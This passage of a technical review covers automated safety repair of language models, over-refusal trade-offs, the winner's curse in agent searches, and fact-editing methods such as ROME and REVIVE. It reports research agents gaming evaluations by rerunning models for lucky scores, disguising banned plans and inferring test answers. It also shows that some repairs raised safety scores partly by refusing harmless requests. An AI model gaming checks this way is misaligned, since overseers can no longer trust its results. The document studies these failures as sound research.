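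These studies also disagree about whether safer models must refuse more harmless requests. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones across 32 models, and *SSP-Bench* found 0.84. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no correlation across 21 open models between refusing harmless prompts and producing harmful content. The studies tested different models, but they also defined safety differently. Al Hasan and Biswas count a harmless answer to a toxic prompt as safe, while the other two studies measure how often a model refuses. If a model can be safe without refusing, the trade-off is less strict than the high correlations suggest. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe-completions" instead of hard refusals, and reports that the model became both safer and more helpful.

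AI companies now keep their own matched sets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the model refused 0% of benign requests and responded harmlessly to 94.7% of harmful ones. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on claude.ai, the figures were 0.34% and 99.5%. Anthropic ran these tests without the separate classifiers that block some requests to the public model, so the results understate how often users' requests are wrongly blocked. A developer can adjust such classifiers without retraining the model. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. If the over-refusal is in the weights, the developer has to repair the model again.

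### The rule for accepting a repair

Zhang and colleagues wanted a repaired model to fail on fewer than 5% of harmful queries and lose no more than 1% (presumably one percentage point) on capability benchmarks. Among the candidates that met both conditions, they preferred the one with the lowest false positive rate on benign queries.

The order of these conditions matters. The first requires most of the benefit B from the earlier formula, and the other two limit side effects, which make up H. But the rule sets no maximum for false positives. If every candidate that met the first two conditions overreacted to 30% of the benign queries, the rule would still select one of them. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports a separate refusal rate for each side of its held-out pairs, so readers can see this kind of bad tradeoff. A developer could then cap both rates.

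Both of A3's rates come from a judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues told it whether each query was unsafe and what a good response would look like, which made its task easier. Even so, if the judge is wrong a few percent of the time, its errors could determine whether a repair falls above or below the 5% line.

### What A3 fixed in Qwen

Most of the experiments used Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A3 substantially reduced all three kinds of failure on the queries it had generated. On the final test for sycophancy, the repaired model failed on 5.3% of harmful queries and overreacted to 1.1% of benign ones. The failure rate is slightly above the target, but the test was small. It used ten percent of the 50 to 60 hypotheses, which is five or six hypotheses and roughly 110 harmful queries. The model therefore failed on about six harmful queries, with a standard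 error of around two percentage points, and overreacted to one benign query.

Zhang and colleagues also tried simpler repairs. For nested jailbreaks, they used Bloom to generate ten times as many prompts as they needed, kept the tenth that drew the worst responses, rewrote those responses and fine-tuned on the result. The repaired model failed on 19% of the harmful validation queries and 12.7% of those in the final test, missing the 5% target on both. It also overreacted to 8.3% of the benign validation queries. Zhang and colleagues attribute A3's advantage to its adaptive search for hypotheses and its adjustment of the data mix, but this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

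Fine-tuning on an existing dataset for reducing sycophancy, with the best settings from A3, did even worse, making the model more sycophantic on both of A3's test sets. Putting 20 examples in the prompt, without changing the weights, left a failure rate of 35% on the final test.

Benchmarks from other researchers give a more independent check, because A3 did not write their questions:

| Test | Original model | After sycophancy repair | After neutrality repair |
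|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 68.0% ± 2.3 | 42.0% ± 2.5 | – |
| Political neutrality (higher is better) | 45.7% ± 2.5 | – | 70.4% ± 2.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge and reasoning | 52.9% ± 2.5 | 52.4% ± 2.5 | 52.4% ± 2.5 |
| GPQA, advanced science | 31.5% ± 2.3 | 33.5% ± 2.3 | 31.2% ± 2.3 |

The first two rows show large improvements, far outside the margins of error. The results also depend heavily on who wrote the test. The model that failed about 5% of the time on A3's sycophancy queries still scored 42% on the outside benchmark. None of these external tests measures over-refusal, so the only evidence that the repaired models still answer harmless requests comes from queries that A3 generated.

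The last two rows can't show that the repairs met the capability condition. The rule allows a loss of one point, but each score has an error of about 2.5 points. The measured half-point loss on MMLU-Pro is therefore consistent with no loss or with a loss of several points.

The published errors match one standard error on about 400 questions. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 3.5 points. A repair that did no damage would then appear to exceed the one-point limit 39% of the time, and a repair that really lowered the score by three points would pass 29% of the time. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would probably narrow the error, but Zhang and colleagues give only the overall scores. By default, the code runs both benchmarks while the agent is tuning, so their results may have influenced the choice of repair,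 and they are not held-out tests of it.

Qwen 2.5 7B is also an old, small model. It rarely over-refused to begin with (0.8% on OR-Bench in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit), which may have made it easier to repair without many false positives. The sycophancy benchmark in the table would be little help in testing A3 on stronger models, since *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found the benchmark saturated on the four current models it examined.

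### What happened with Llama 3.1

Zhang and colleagues tried the sycophancy repair on one other model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used a fixed recipe that they had tuned by hand for Qwen, with 15% ordinary instruction data and 85% generated queries, and Llama's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 46% to 12%. Most questions in that test have ten possible answers, so the model was doing little better than guessing. The recipe uses LoRA by default, so LoRA evidently does not prevent severe forgetting when the other settings are wrong.

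A3's agent avoided this collapse by reversing the proportions, giving 85% of the training budget to ordinary data and 15% to the fix. The failure rate on harmful queries fell by a little more than two percentage points, and the false positive rate fell by six. But on test sets the size of Qwen's, two points is only a handful of answers.

The agent noticed that Llama needed different settings, which is an advantage over a fixed recipe, but it could not find settings that removed much of the sycophancy and also preserved the model's general ability. For models that forget this easily, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding the safety examples to the general post-training data, the large collection used to turn a text predictor into an assistant, instead of fine-tuning the finished model. A developer would then have to repeat that whole stage of training to make the repair.

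## AI agents that search for their own repair methods

A3's agent chose the training examples and settings, but its repair was always LoRA fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also let agents choose the training method. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, could write almost any training program, try it on a small open model, see the score and try again. They proposed 1,601 methods across ten kinds of failure. A search that large will find some methods that fix the failure and others that only score well.

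### How the search works

The ten failures include sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks, hallucination, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool result). For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked a model with two to seven billion parameters and plenty of room to improve. Four agents surveyed the published research, and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. A shared leaderboard let the agents build on one another's results.

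The evaluator ran three to five safety benchmarks and calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the repair had closed on each:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the score is zero, so an agent can't score well by fixing only the easiest part of a problem.

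According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Sycophancy was at the low end, and its result depended heavily on the training method. When Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the best method closed 6% of the gap. This rose to 18.7% when the agents could also train the model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. With no restriction it reached 26.4%, mainly because the agents first steered the frozen copy away from sycophancy. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

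More than half of the methods used matched pairs, much like A3's harmful and benign queries. For example, the winning repair for deception trained the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. Training only on the prompts with false statements might have taught the model to contradict everything.

### What each safeguard can catch

The agents were not allowed to train the model on benchmark data or on answers written by themselves or any larger model. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code before each run to enforce this. Without the rule, an agent could have taught a small model to imitate Claude. That wouldn't help a developer fix its strongest model, which has no better model to imitate. A method can still follow the rule and have side effects that damage the model.

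To protect general ability, the evaluator rejected methods that significantly lowered the score on MMLU (300 general-knowledge questions), GSM8K (200 school maths problems) or IFEval (200 prompts with instructions that a program can check). A drop counted as significant only if the 95% confidence intervals before and after the repair did not overlap. On tests this short, the score must fall by roughly 11 to 13 points to meet that standard. If a repair lowered a model's true IFEval score from 70% to 60%, the evaluator would reject it only about a quarter of the time.

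Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, fell for all ten reported repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet every repair passed the capability gate. The repair for reward hacking also lowered the maths score by 10 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if the repairs had no effect on instruction-following, all ten IFEval scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times, or somewhat more often because several repairs share a target model. Anthropic's summary says the fixes work "without degrading capabilities", which is too strong. Chen and colleagues say the gate rules out a collapse. It can't detect losses in skills that its three tests leave out, such as writing in other languages.

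The held-out benchmark tests for the same failure with material the agents never saw. For prompt injection, it used a setting where the model uses tools. This can expose a repair that works only on the benchmarks used in the search. In a separate experiment, agents optimised a repair for a single prompt-injection benchmark. The repair closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it widened the gap by 12% on a third.

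In the main runs, which used several benchmarks, the top method on each leaderboard beat the original model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. However, a held-out test for sycophancy can't detect lost maths skills or new refusals. Chen and colleagues also chose each held-out test to probe the same cause of failure as the other benchmarks for that failure. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, so a repair could pass the held-out test after fixing only one.

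The last check was an open-ended Petri audit, with conversations of one, three or five turns. Such an audit can reveal a repair that works on short test questions but fails in longer conversations. The repaired models behaved better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length. Each audit tested only for the failure being repaired, so it would probably miss a new fault the repair introduced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so the scores depend on its accuracy.

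### How refusing more raises a safety score

Chen and colleagues also ran two searches that addressed ten safety problems at once, on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, using a Petri audit of 548 adversarial conversations to score their results. Extra checks rejected any model that wrote gibberish, showed more signs of recognising the test, got significantly worse on any of the ten problems or refused more harmless requests.

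On the smaller of the two models, 69 of the 73 rejected submissions failed the over-refusal gate. These included the highest-scoring submission, which scored 48, against 22 for the best submission that passed, and was safer on nine of the ten problems. On the larger model, 84 of 90 rejections involved over-refusal. Without this gate, the search would have selected models that looked much safer partly because they were less willing to help.

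The experiments with a single benchmark had the same result. Among repairs scored on HarmBench, those that failed the over-refusal gate closed 80% of the safety gap, while those that passed closed 29%. One rejected model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

Both winning submissions in the week-long searches only just passed the over-refusal gate. When a search makes hundreds of attempts near a limit, some will pass because of measurement error. The gate also measured refusals within the adversarial conversations rather than on a separate set of harmless requests like the one A3 used, so it could miss a model that had become too cautious with everyday questions.

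### Why the winning score overstates the repair

An agent that picks the method with the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick one that is good but whose score was also raised by luck. Statisticians call the resulting error the winner's curse. One definition in *Valuing Winners* (2026) is the difference between the estimate for the chosen option and its true average.

Suppose a model passes 60% of a 200-question safety test, and an agent tries 16 repairs that each raise its true pass rate to 70%. The standard error of one score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. The best of 16 independent scores is expected to exceed their true mean by 1.77 standard errors (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*), so the winning repair will score about 70 + 1.77 × 3.2 = 76% on average. The agent would report a gain of 16 points when the real gain is 10. With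 150 repairs, the multiplier rises to about 2.65 and the reported gain to 19 points.

In practice, some repairs are better than others. If their true pass rates also vary around 70%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, half of the winner's lead over the average is real and half is luck:

| Repairs tried | True quality of the repairs | Winner's average score | Winner's true pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
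| 16 | All the same | 76% | 70% |
| 150 | All the same | 79% | 70% |
| 16 | Varies | 78% | 74% |
| 150 | Varies | 82% | 76% |

Searching is still worthwhile when repairs vary in quality, since the winner of the 150 is six points better than the average repair, although its score makes it look twelve points better. Retesting the winner on 200 new questions would remove this bias, but the new score would still have a standard error of about three points. The example assumes independent errors, whereas repairs tested on the same questions share some of their error, which makes the exaggeration smaller.

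Hu and Tang measured the effect in Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored higher. When the models used 16 questions to choose between versions, the final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The models changed their prompts rather than their weights, but they selected versions in the same way. Scoring the first and final versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about six points.

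The benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study had about 200 questions each, and combining several reduces the noise further. Even so, they acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 scores is biased upwards. Some agents tried to exploit the noise by rerunning the same model in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model" in its reasoning. A monitor that read the agents' records after the runs found 39 attempts at cheating, 26 of which were reruns of this kind. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, but the other attempts, such as imitating a benchmark's format or disguising a banned plan, did not.

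A higher leaderboard score didn't always mean better behaviour in the audits either. On Petri's ten-point scale for deception, where lower is safer, the original model scored 7.5, a repair from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the figures were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point the benchmarks may stop measuring anything relevant to the audit, or that such small models have little room left to improve. Luck could also have raised the top leaderboard scores.

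Choosing a repair by its test results can also make its side effects look smaller than they are. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026), an OpenAI model repaired a version of Google's Gemma 4 that someone had altered to remove its refusals. The agent could test candidate repairs repeatedly on 338 questions, but a candidate was eligible only if it raised refusals of harmless requests by no more than five percentage points. A judge then graded results on 337 new questions, three times each. Judgments of harmful assistance fell from 470 out of 663 to one, but judgments that the model had refused a harmless request rose from zero to 25 out of 348, or 7.2%, which exceeded the limit. The 7.2% figure is uncertain because it covers only 116 questions.

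Chen and colleagues ranked the methods on the main benchmarks, used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, and then tested that choice with the Petri audits. Because they didn't use the audits to choose the repair, the audit results don't have this upward bias.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

The study included 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

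The people had to submit their ideas without seeing any results. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and trained the model with three random seeds. The agents could see what had failed, revise it and keep the best of about 150 attempts. This difference probably mattered most for the capability gate, because a method that failed it scored zero and the people had no chance to make a small correction and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the gate and scored above zero.

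Anthropic's chart for deception makes the difference between the agents and human researchers look particularly large because it compares the agents' best run, which closed 82% of the gap, with the average for six researchers, which was 20%. Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human idea, which did much better than that average. Both methods centered on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

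Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that agents can find promising methods on a scale that people can't match, not as a direct comparison between the two. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. The team also started 30 searches from human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 without them. This comparison is fairer, and it suggests that the agents didn't need human ideas to start from, although all of them had read the published research first.

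### An earlier search whose gains did not carry over

In April 2026, Anthropic published a similar experiment on a different problem, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents to find ways of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

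Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 in another five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. However, the agents could submit answers to the test server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between methods.

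Some agents also exploited the scoring. They found patterns in the data that gave away answers, kept the luckiest of many training runs or inferred test answers from the scores they received. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these exploits, and agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified such entries, so the exploits don't account for the 0.97 result.

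The methods were less reliable on new tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They ran only one trial, and the method they used had scored 0.78 in the original search, so the method that scored 0.97 might have done better. They suspect the result was partly due to how they measured the model's preferences.

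Chen and colleagues' later study removed some of these opportunities. Its agents submitted trained models instead of answers, and they never saw the test questions. The agents' methods also worked when the researchers applied them to models up to 4.7 times larger. But those models were still far smaller than production models, so this result does not show that a method found on a small model will work on a leading one.

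### Repairing an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

To test at production scale, Chen and colleagues ran a new search directly on the model they wanted to repair. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could create training data but not change the training method. It had to address all ten failures together without significantly worsening any of them, and without making the model refuse more or recognise tests more often.

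Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had full alignment training, closed 72%. The 65% is probably somewhat inflated because it is the highest score on the same audit that guided the search. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

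Anthropic hopes that models will eventually align their stronger successors in this way. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automating alignment research could lead people to believe a badly misaligned model is safe, even if the research agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues reply that their task is safer to automate than most because an objective benchmark, rather than fallible human judgment, decides whether a repair works. That defence is reasonable for the experiments on small models, at least for the behaviours their benchmarks measure, but it is weaker for the Opus experiment, where a judge model scored the conversations.

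## Editing single facts, from locating them to the damage edits leave

A3 and the agents from Chen and colleagues changed a model's habits, such as flattery or deception, usually by training on hundreds or thousands of examples. Fact editing aims to change much less. If a model names the wrong head of a company, a developer may want to correct that answer and nothing else. Since 2022, many researchers have tried to do this by finding where the network stores a fact and then changing the weights there. Fact editing is therefore a good test of whether knowing a fault's location helps a developer repair it.

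### How to locate a fact and rewrite it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method for each step. The method for finding facts, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the researcher records all the model's activations.
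2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but puts back one clean activation, at one layer and one position in the sentence, and sees how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

In a similar example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring an activation recovers much of that probability, the activation must carry information about the fact. Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points.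 Most of the effect at that position came from the feed-forward modules, the part of each layer that processes one position at a time.

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats a weight matrix W in one of these modules as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the key, represents the subject, and W turns it into another list v, the value, which carries what the model recalls about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME averages the key for "Space Needle" over 50 short random texts that end with the name. Call this k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes "Paris" the likely answer, and replaces W with

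Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the lookup for "Space Needle" now returns the new value. For any other key k, the output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction measures how much the two keys overlap. A subject with no overlap keeps its old value, while one with an overlap of 0.1 receives a tenth of the change intended for the Space Needle. Even an edit that works perfectly on its target can therefore affect other subjects with similar keys.

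Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from 21,919 false statements. They chose false ones because a model that gives the new answer must have got it from the edit. They used three main measures, which later studies have kept with some variations:

- Edit success is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one.
- Generalisation is the same share on rephrased prompts.
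- Locality is the share of unrelated facts that survive. In CounterFact, these concern similar subjects for which the old answer is still right, such as other landmarks in Seattle, and the model passes if it still prefers the old answer to the new one.

| GPT-2 XL, one edit at a time | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
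| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the new fact but spread it to similar subjects. Limiting the weight changes protected those subjects, but the model often lost the new fact when the wording changed. ROME did well at teaching the fact, keeping it when the wording changed, and leaving similar subjects alone. Its weaknesses were smaller. Fifteen volunteers found its text somewhat less fluent than text from the limited fine-tuning, and an edit to what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change what it says when asked for Seattle's landmark. Meng and colleagues meant ROME mainly as a tool for studying how models store facts. They found that edits worked best, on average, in the middle layers where tracing had found the strongest effects, and took this as confirmation that they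 had found the right place.

### Why a fact's location is a poor guide to where to edit

Hase and colleagues checked this for individual facts instead of averages. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, already knew. They traced each fact and then tried to overwrite it at nine of the model's 28 layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

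rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

Tracing results barely predicted where an edit would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, but the edits still worked. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

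When almost every edit succeeds, tracing has little variation to explain, and the difference between layers probably comes mostly from failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored generalisation and locality instead, and when they used other editing methods and a second dataset. They also tried tasks that seem closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation, in an artificial task that added the same noise to the subject's name as tracing does.

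This was the first clear evidence that locating a fact does not show where to edit it. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some happen to. Because each layer adds to the output of earlier ones, an edit in one place may override what the model has stored in another. Tracing did help in one respect, by drawing attention to the end of the subject's name, where ROME works best on average. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and two models that are small by current standards.

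### Whether a successful edit confirms a location

Researchers also edit the part of a network that seems to control a behaviour and treat a change in the behaviour as evidence that they picked the right part. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this reasoning on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. The model has 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. An earlier method had selected the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, and steered them to make the model more truthful.

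The 16 selected heads did much better than random sets of 16 with the earlier method's steering vectors. This is weaker evidence that the selected heads are special than it looks, because the method used the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors. Wang and Veitch instead trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Random sets then often did as well as the selected one, and about as well as training all the heads together. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were each enough on their own, though none of the five was good at separating true answers from false ones.

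A successful edit can be weak evidence that the edited part of a model controls the behavior. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 heads controls truthfulness, and editing that head always works. If edits to other heads work 5 times out of 24, then by Bayes' rule a success multiplies the odds that the edited head is the right one by 4.8. For a head chosen at random, the probability rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%. ROME succeeded at almost every layer of GPT-J, so a successful ROME edit at one layer is even weaker evidence that the layer stores the fact.

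Wang and Veitch studied one behaviour in one small model. The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may reveal something about what the model represents even if they are no better places to intervene. A developer repairing a model should therefore try edits in several places and compare their effects. The same problem affects steering with features found by an SAE.

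### When a single edit breaks the model

Meng and colleagues' locality scores suggested that ROME did little damage on average. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, by Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), reported exceptions. Adding the single fact that Elon Musk acquired Twitter left GPT-J unable to write coherent text. On CounterFact, individual ROME edits caused GPT-2 XL to collapse in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama 2 7B in 21.

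Running a full set of benchmarks after every edit would be slow, so Yang and colleagues proposed perplexity as a cheap alarm. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log(probability given to each token))

A perplexity of 50 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. GPT-J started at 50 on Yang and colleagues' test sentences, and its worst edit raised this to about 184,000. The model's accuracy on PIQA, a test of practical common sense with two options per question, fell from 75% to 52%. Yang and colleagues counted an edit as a collapse if perplexity passed 1,000, which they could check with only 50 sentences.

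Locality scores could misrepresent how much an edit damaged a model's general abilities. After an edit changed the maker of the product Motion from Apple to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL had a perfect locality score, but its perplexity was 6,275 and its PIQA accuracy was near random. After another edit changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, the locality score was zero, although perplexity and PIQA accuracy had hardly changed.

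Averages also hide failures this rare. The 85 collapses in GPT-J are about 0.4% of the records in CounterFact. If every edit carries that risk, a developer who makes 180 edits in a row has an even chance of at least one collapse. Rare collapses can also account for most of the expected harm from a repair. Suppose an edit has a benefit B of 100 and a collapse does 100,000 in harm. A 0.4% risk then adds 400 to H, the expected side effects, which outweighs the benefit, so no edit is worth making. With a perplexity check, the developer can discard the broken model and return to the saved weights, avoiding most of that harm.

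A perplexity threshold of 1,000 is good at catching collapses but can miss serious losses. Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 107 ordinary edits to Llama 2 7B, leaving out the facts that had caused collapses. Perplexity rose from 37 to 100, far below the threshold, but the model's accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge, fell from 18.6% to 1.2%. After the same number of ROME edits, perplexity was still about 37 and accuracy was 17.3%. A developer would do better to compare perplexity with the original model's than to wait for it to pass the threshold, and should still run other tests before release.

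### The fault in ROME's code

Most of the facts that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had something in common. Their subjects were single, common words at the start of the prompt, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft". Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the collapses to a mismatch between ROME's published formula and its code. The formula uses the averaged key k\* throughout. In some places, the code instead used k°, the key computed from the prompt alone, without any random text before it:

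change to W = (v\* − Wk°) (k\*ᵀC⁻¹) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k°)

In the published formula, the denominator compares k\* with itself, so it is positive and keeps the change to the weights in proportion. The code instead uses a denominator that compares two different keys. If they overlap only 2% as much as they should, dividing by this small number makes the change about 50 times as large.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) found the same mismatch and a reason it matters only for certain facts. These models represent the first token of a text in an unusual way. When "Canada" begins the prompt, k° comes from that first token, but the random texts used for k\* put other tokens before "Canada", so the two keys can be very different. For most longer names, the subject ends later in the prompt and the keys are more alike.

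Using the averaged key everywhere stopped the sudden collapses. Gupta and colleagues, who call this version r-ROME, made 5,000 edits to GPT-J in sequence. At the end, r-ROME had 98% edit success, 96% generalisation and 60% locality, compared with 62%, 59% and 52% for the original code.

The faulty code had scored 99.9% for edit success on separate edits, so the usual measure did not reveal the problem. Damage still built up gradually after the fix. r-ROME's locality was 81% when each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, but 60% after 5,000 edits in sequence. Random guessing would score 50%, since the test compares only two answers. The changes to the weights also kept growing, and general performance still declined over many edits.

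### Thousands of edits and the strongest directions in the weights

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, studied this gradual damage in Llama 3 8B. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction in the input, vᵢ, and produces one direction in the output, uᵢ. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest, with σᵢ measuring each part's strength. When Zhang and colleagues kept only enough of the strongest parts to make up 5% of the total strength, the model retained about 63% of its performance on GLUE, a set of short language-understanding tasks. Random disturbances to the strong directions also hurt performance much more than equally large disturbances to the weak ones.

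They then used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits, 100 at a time. Performance held up for about the first 1,000 edits and had almost completely collapsed by the end. Meanwhile, the strongest directions gradually turned until they were nearly perpendicular to where they started.

Their remedy, REVIVE, filters the change that an editing method wants to make. It writes the change as a sum of terms αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ and deletes every term that involves one of the k strongest input or output directions:

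filtered change = sum of αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ over i > k and j > k

The edit has to use the weaker directions that remain. Because REVIVE acts on the finished change, it works with many existing methods. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT, adding REVIVE raised edit success from 62% to 96% and generalisation from 55% to 85%. MEMIT alone reduced GLUE performance almost to zero by 3,000 edits, while the methods that used REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their original performance after 10,000. REVIVE still gave large improvements in tests with up to 20,000 edits.

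This is progress on collapse, but the remaining damage is considerable. Losing 14% of general performance would be far outside the limit of about one point that Zhang, Sleight and Benton set for A3. Locality after 10,000 edits with MEMIT and REVIVE was 62%, compared with 90% for the unedited model, so the edited model had lost more than two thirds of its margin over the 50% expected by chance.

Adding REVIVE to another editing method, NSE, lowered locality from 86% to 66% but raised generalisation from 44% to 92%. Without REVIVE, NSE's edits had often failed. An edit that does nothing has no side effects, so a high locality score means little unless the edits also work.

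### Preserving the answers that should not change

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) approaches the same problem through fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for making the new answer more probable, even when it is already highly probable, and doesn't restrict how the probabilities of other answers change. These uncontrolled changes can add up over thousands of edits.

KLOD, published in August 2026, makes three changes. It stops raising the probability of the new answer at a threshold, normally 85%. It keeps the probabilities of the other possible answers in their original proportions. It also tries to preserve the model's predictions at earlier points in the prompt, which the edit doesn't need to change.

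Suppose a model asked for someone's native language gives French a probability of 60%, Italian 20%, English 10% and everything else 10%. The edit should change the answer to English. In the ideal case, KLOD raises English to 85% and divides the other 15% in the old proportions, which gives French 10%, Italian 3.3% and everything else 1.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning could also raise English to 85% but make Italian more probable than French.

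Jeong and colleagues compared KLOD with two similar fine-tuning methods by making 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. Their locality score is stricter than Meng and colleagues'. It measures how often the model's predictions on unrelated prompts match those it made before the edits, so the unedited model scores 100%. They measured general ability as the average score on five benchmarks.

| Method | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality | General ability |
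|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.9% | 1.2% | 100% | 62.1% |
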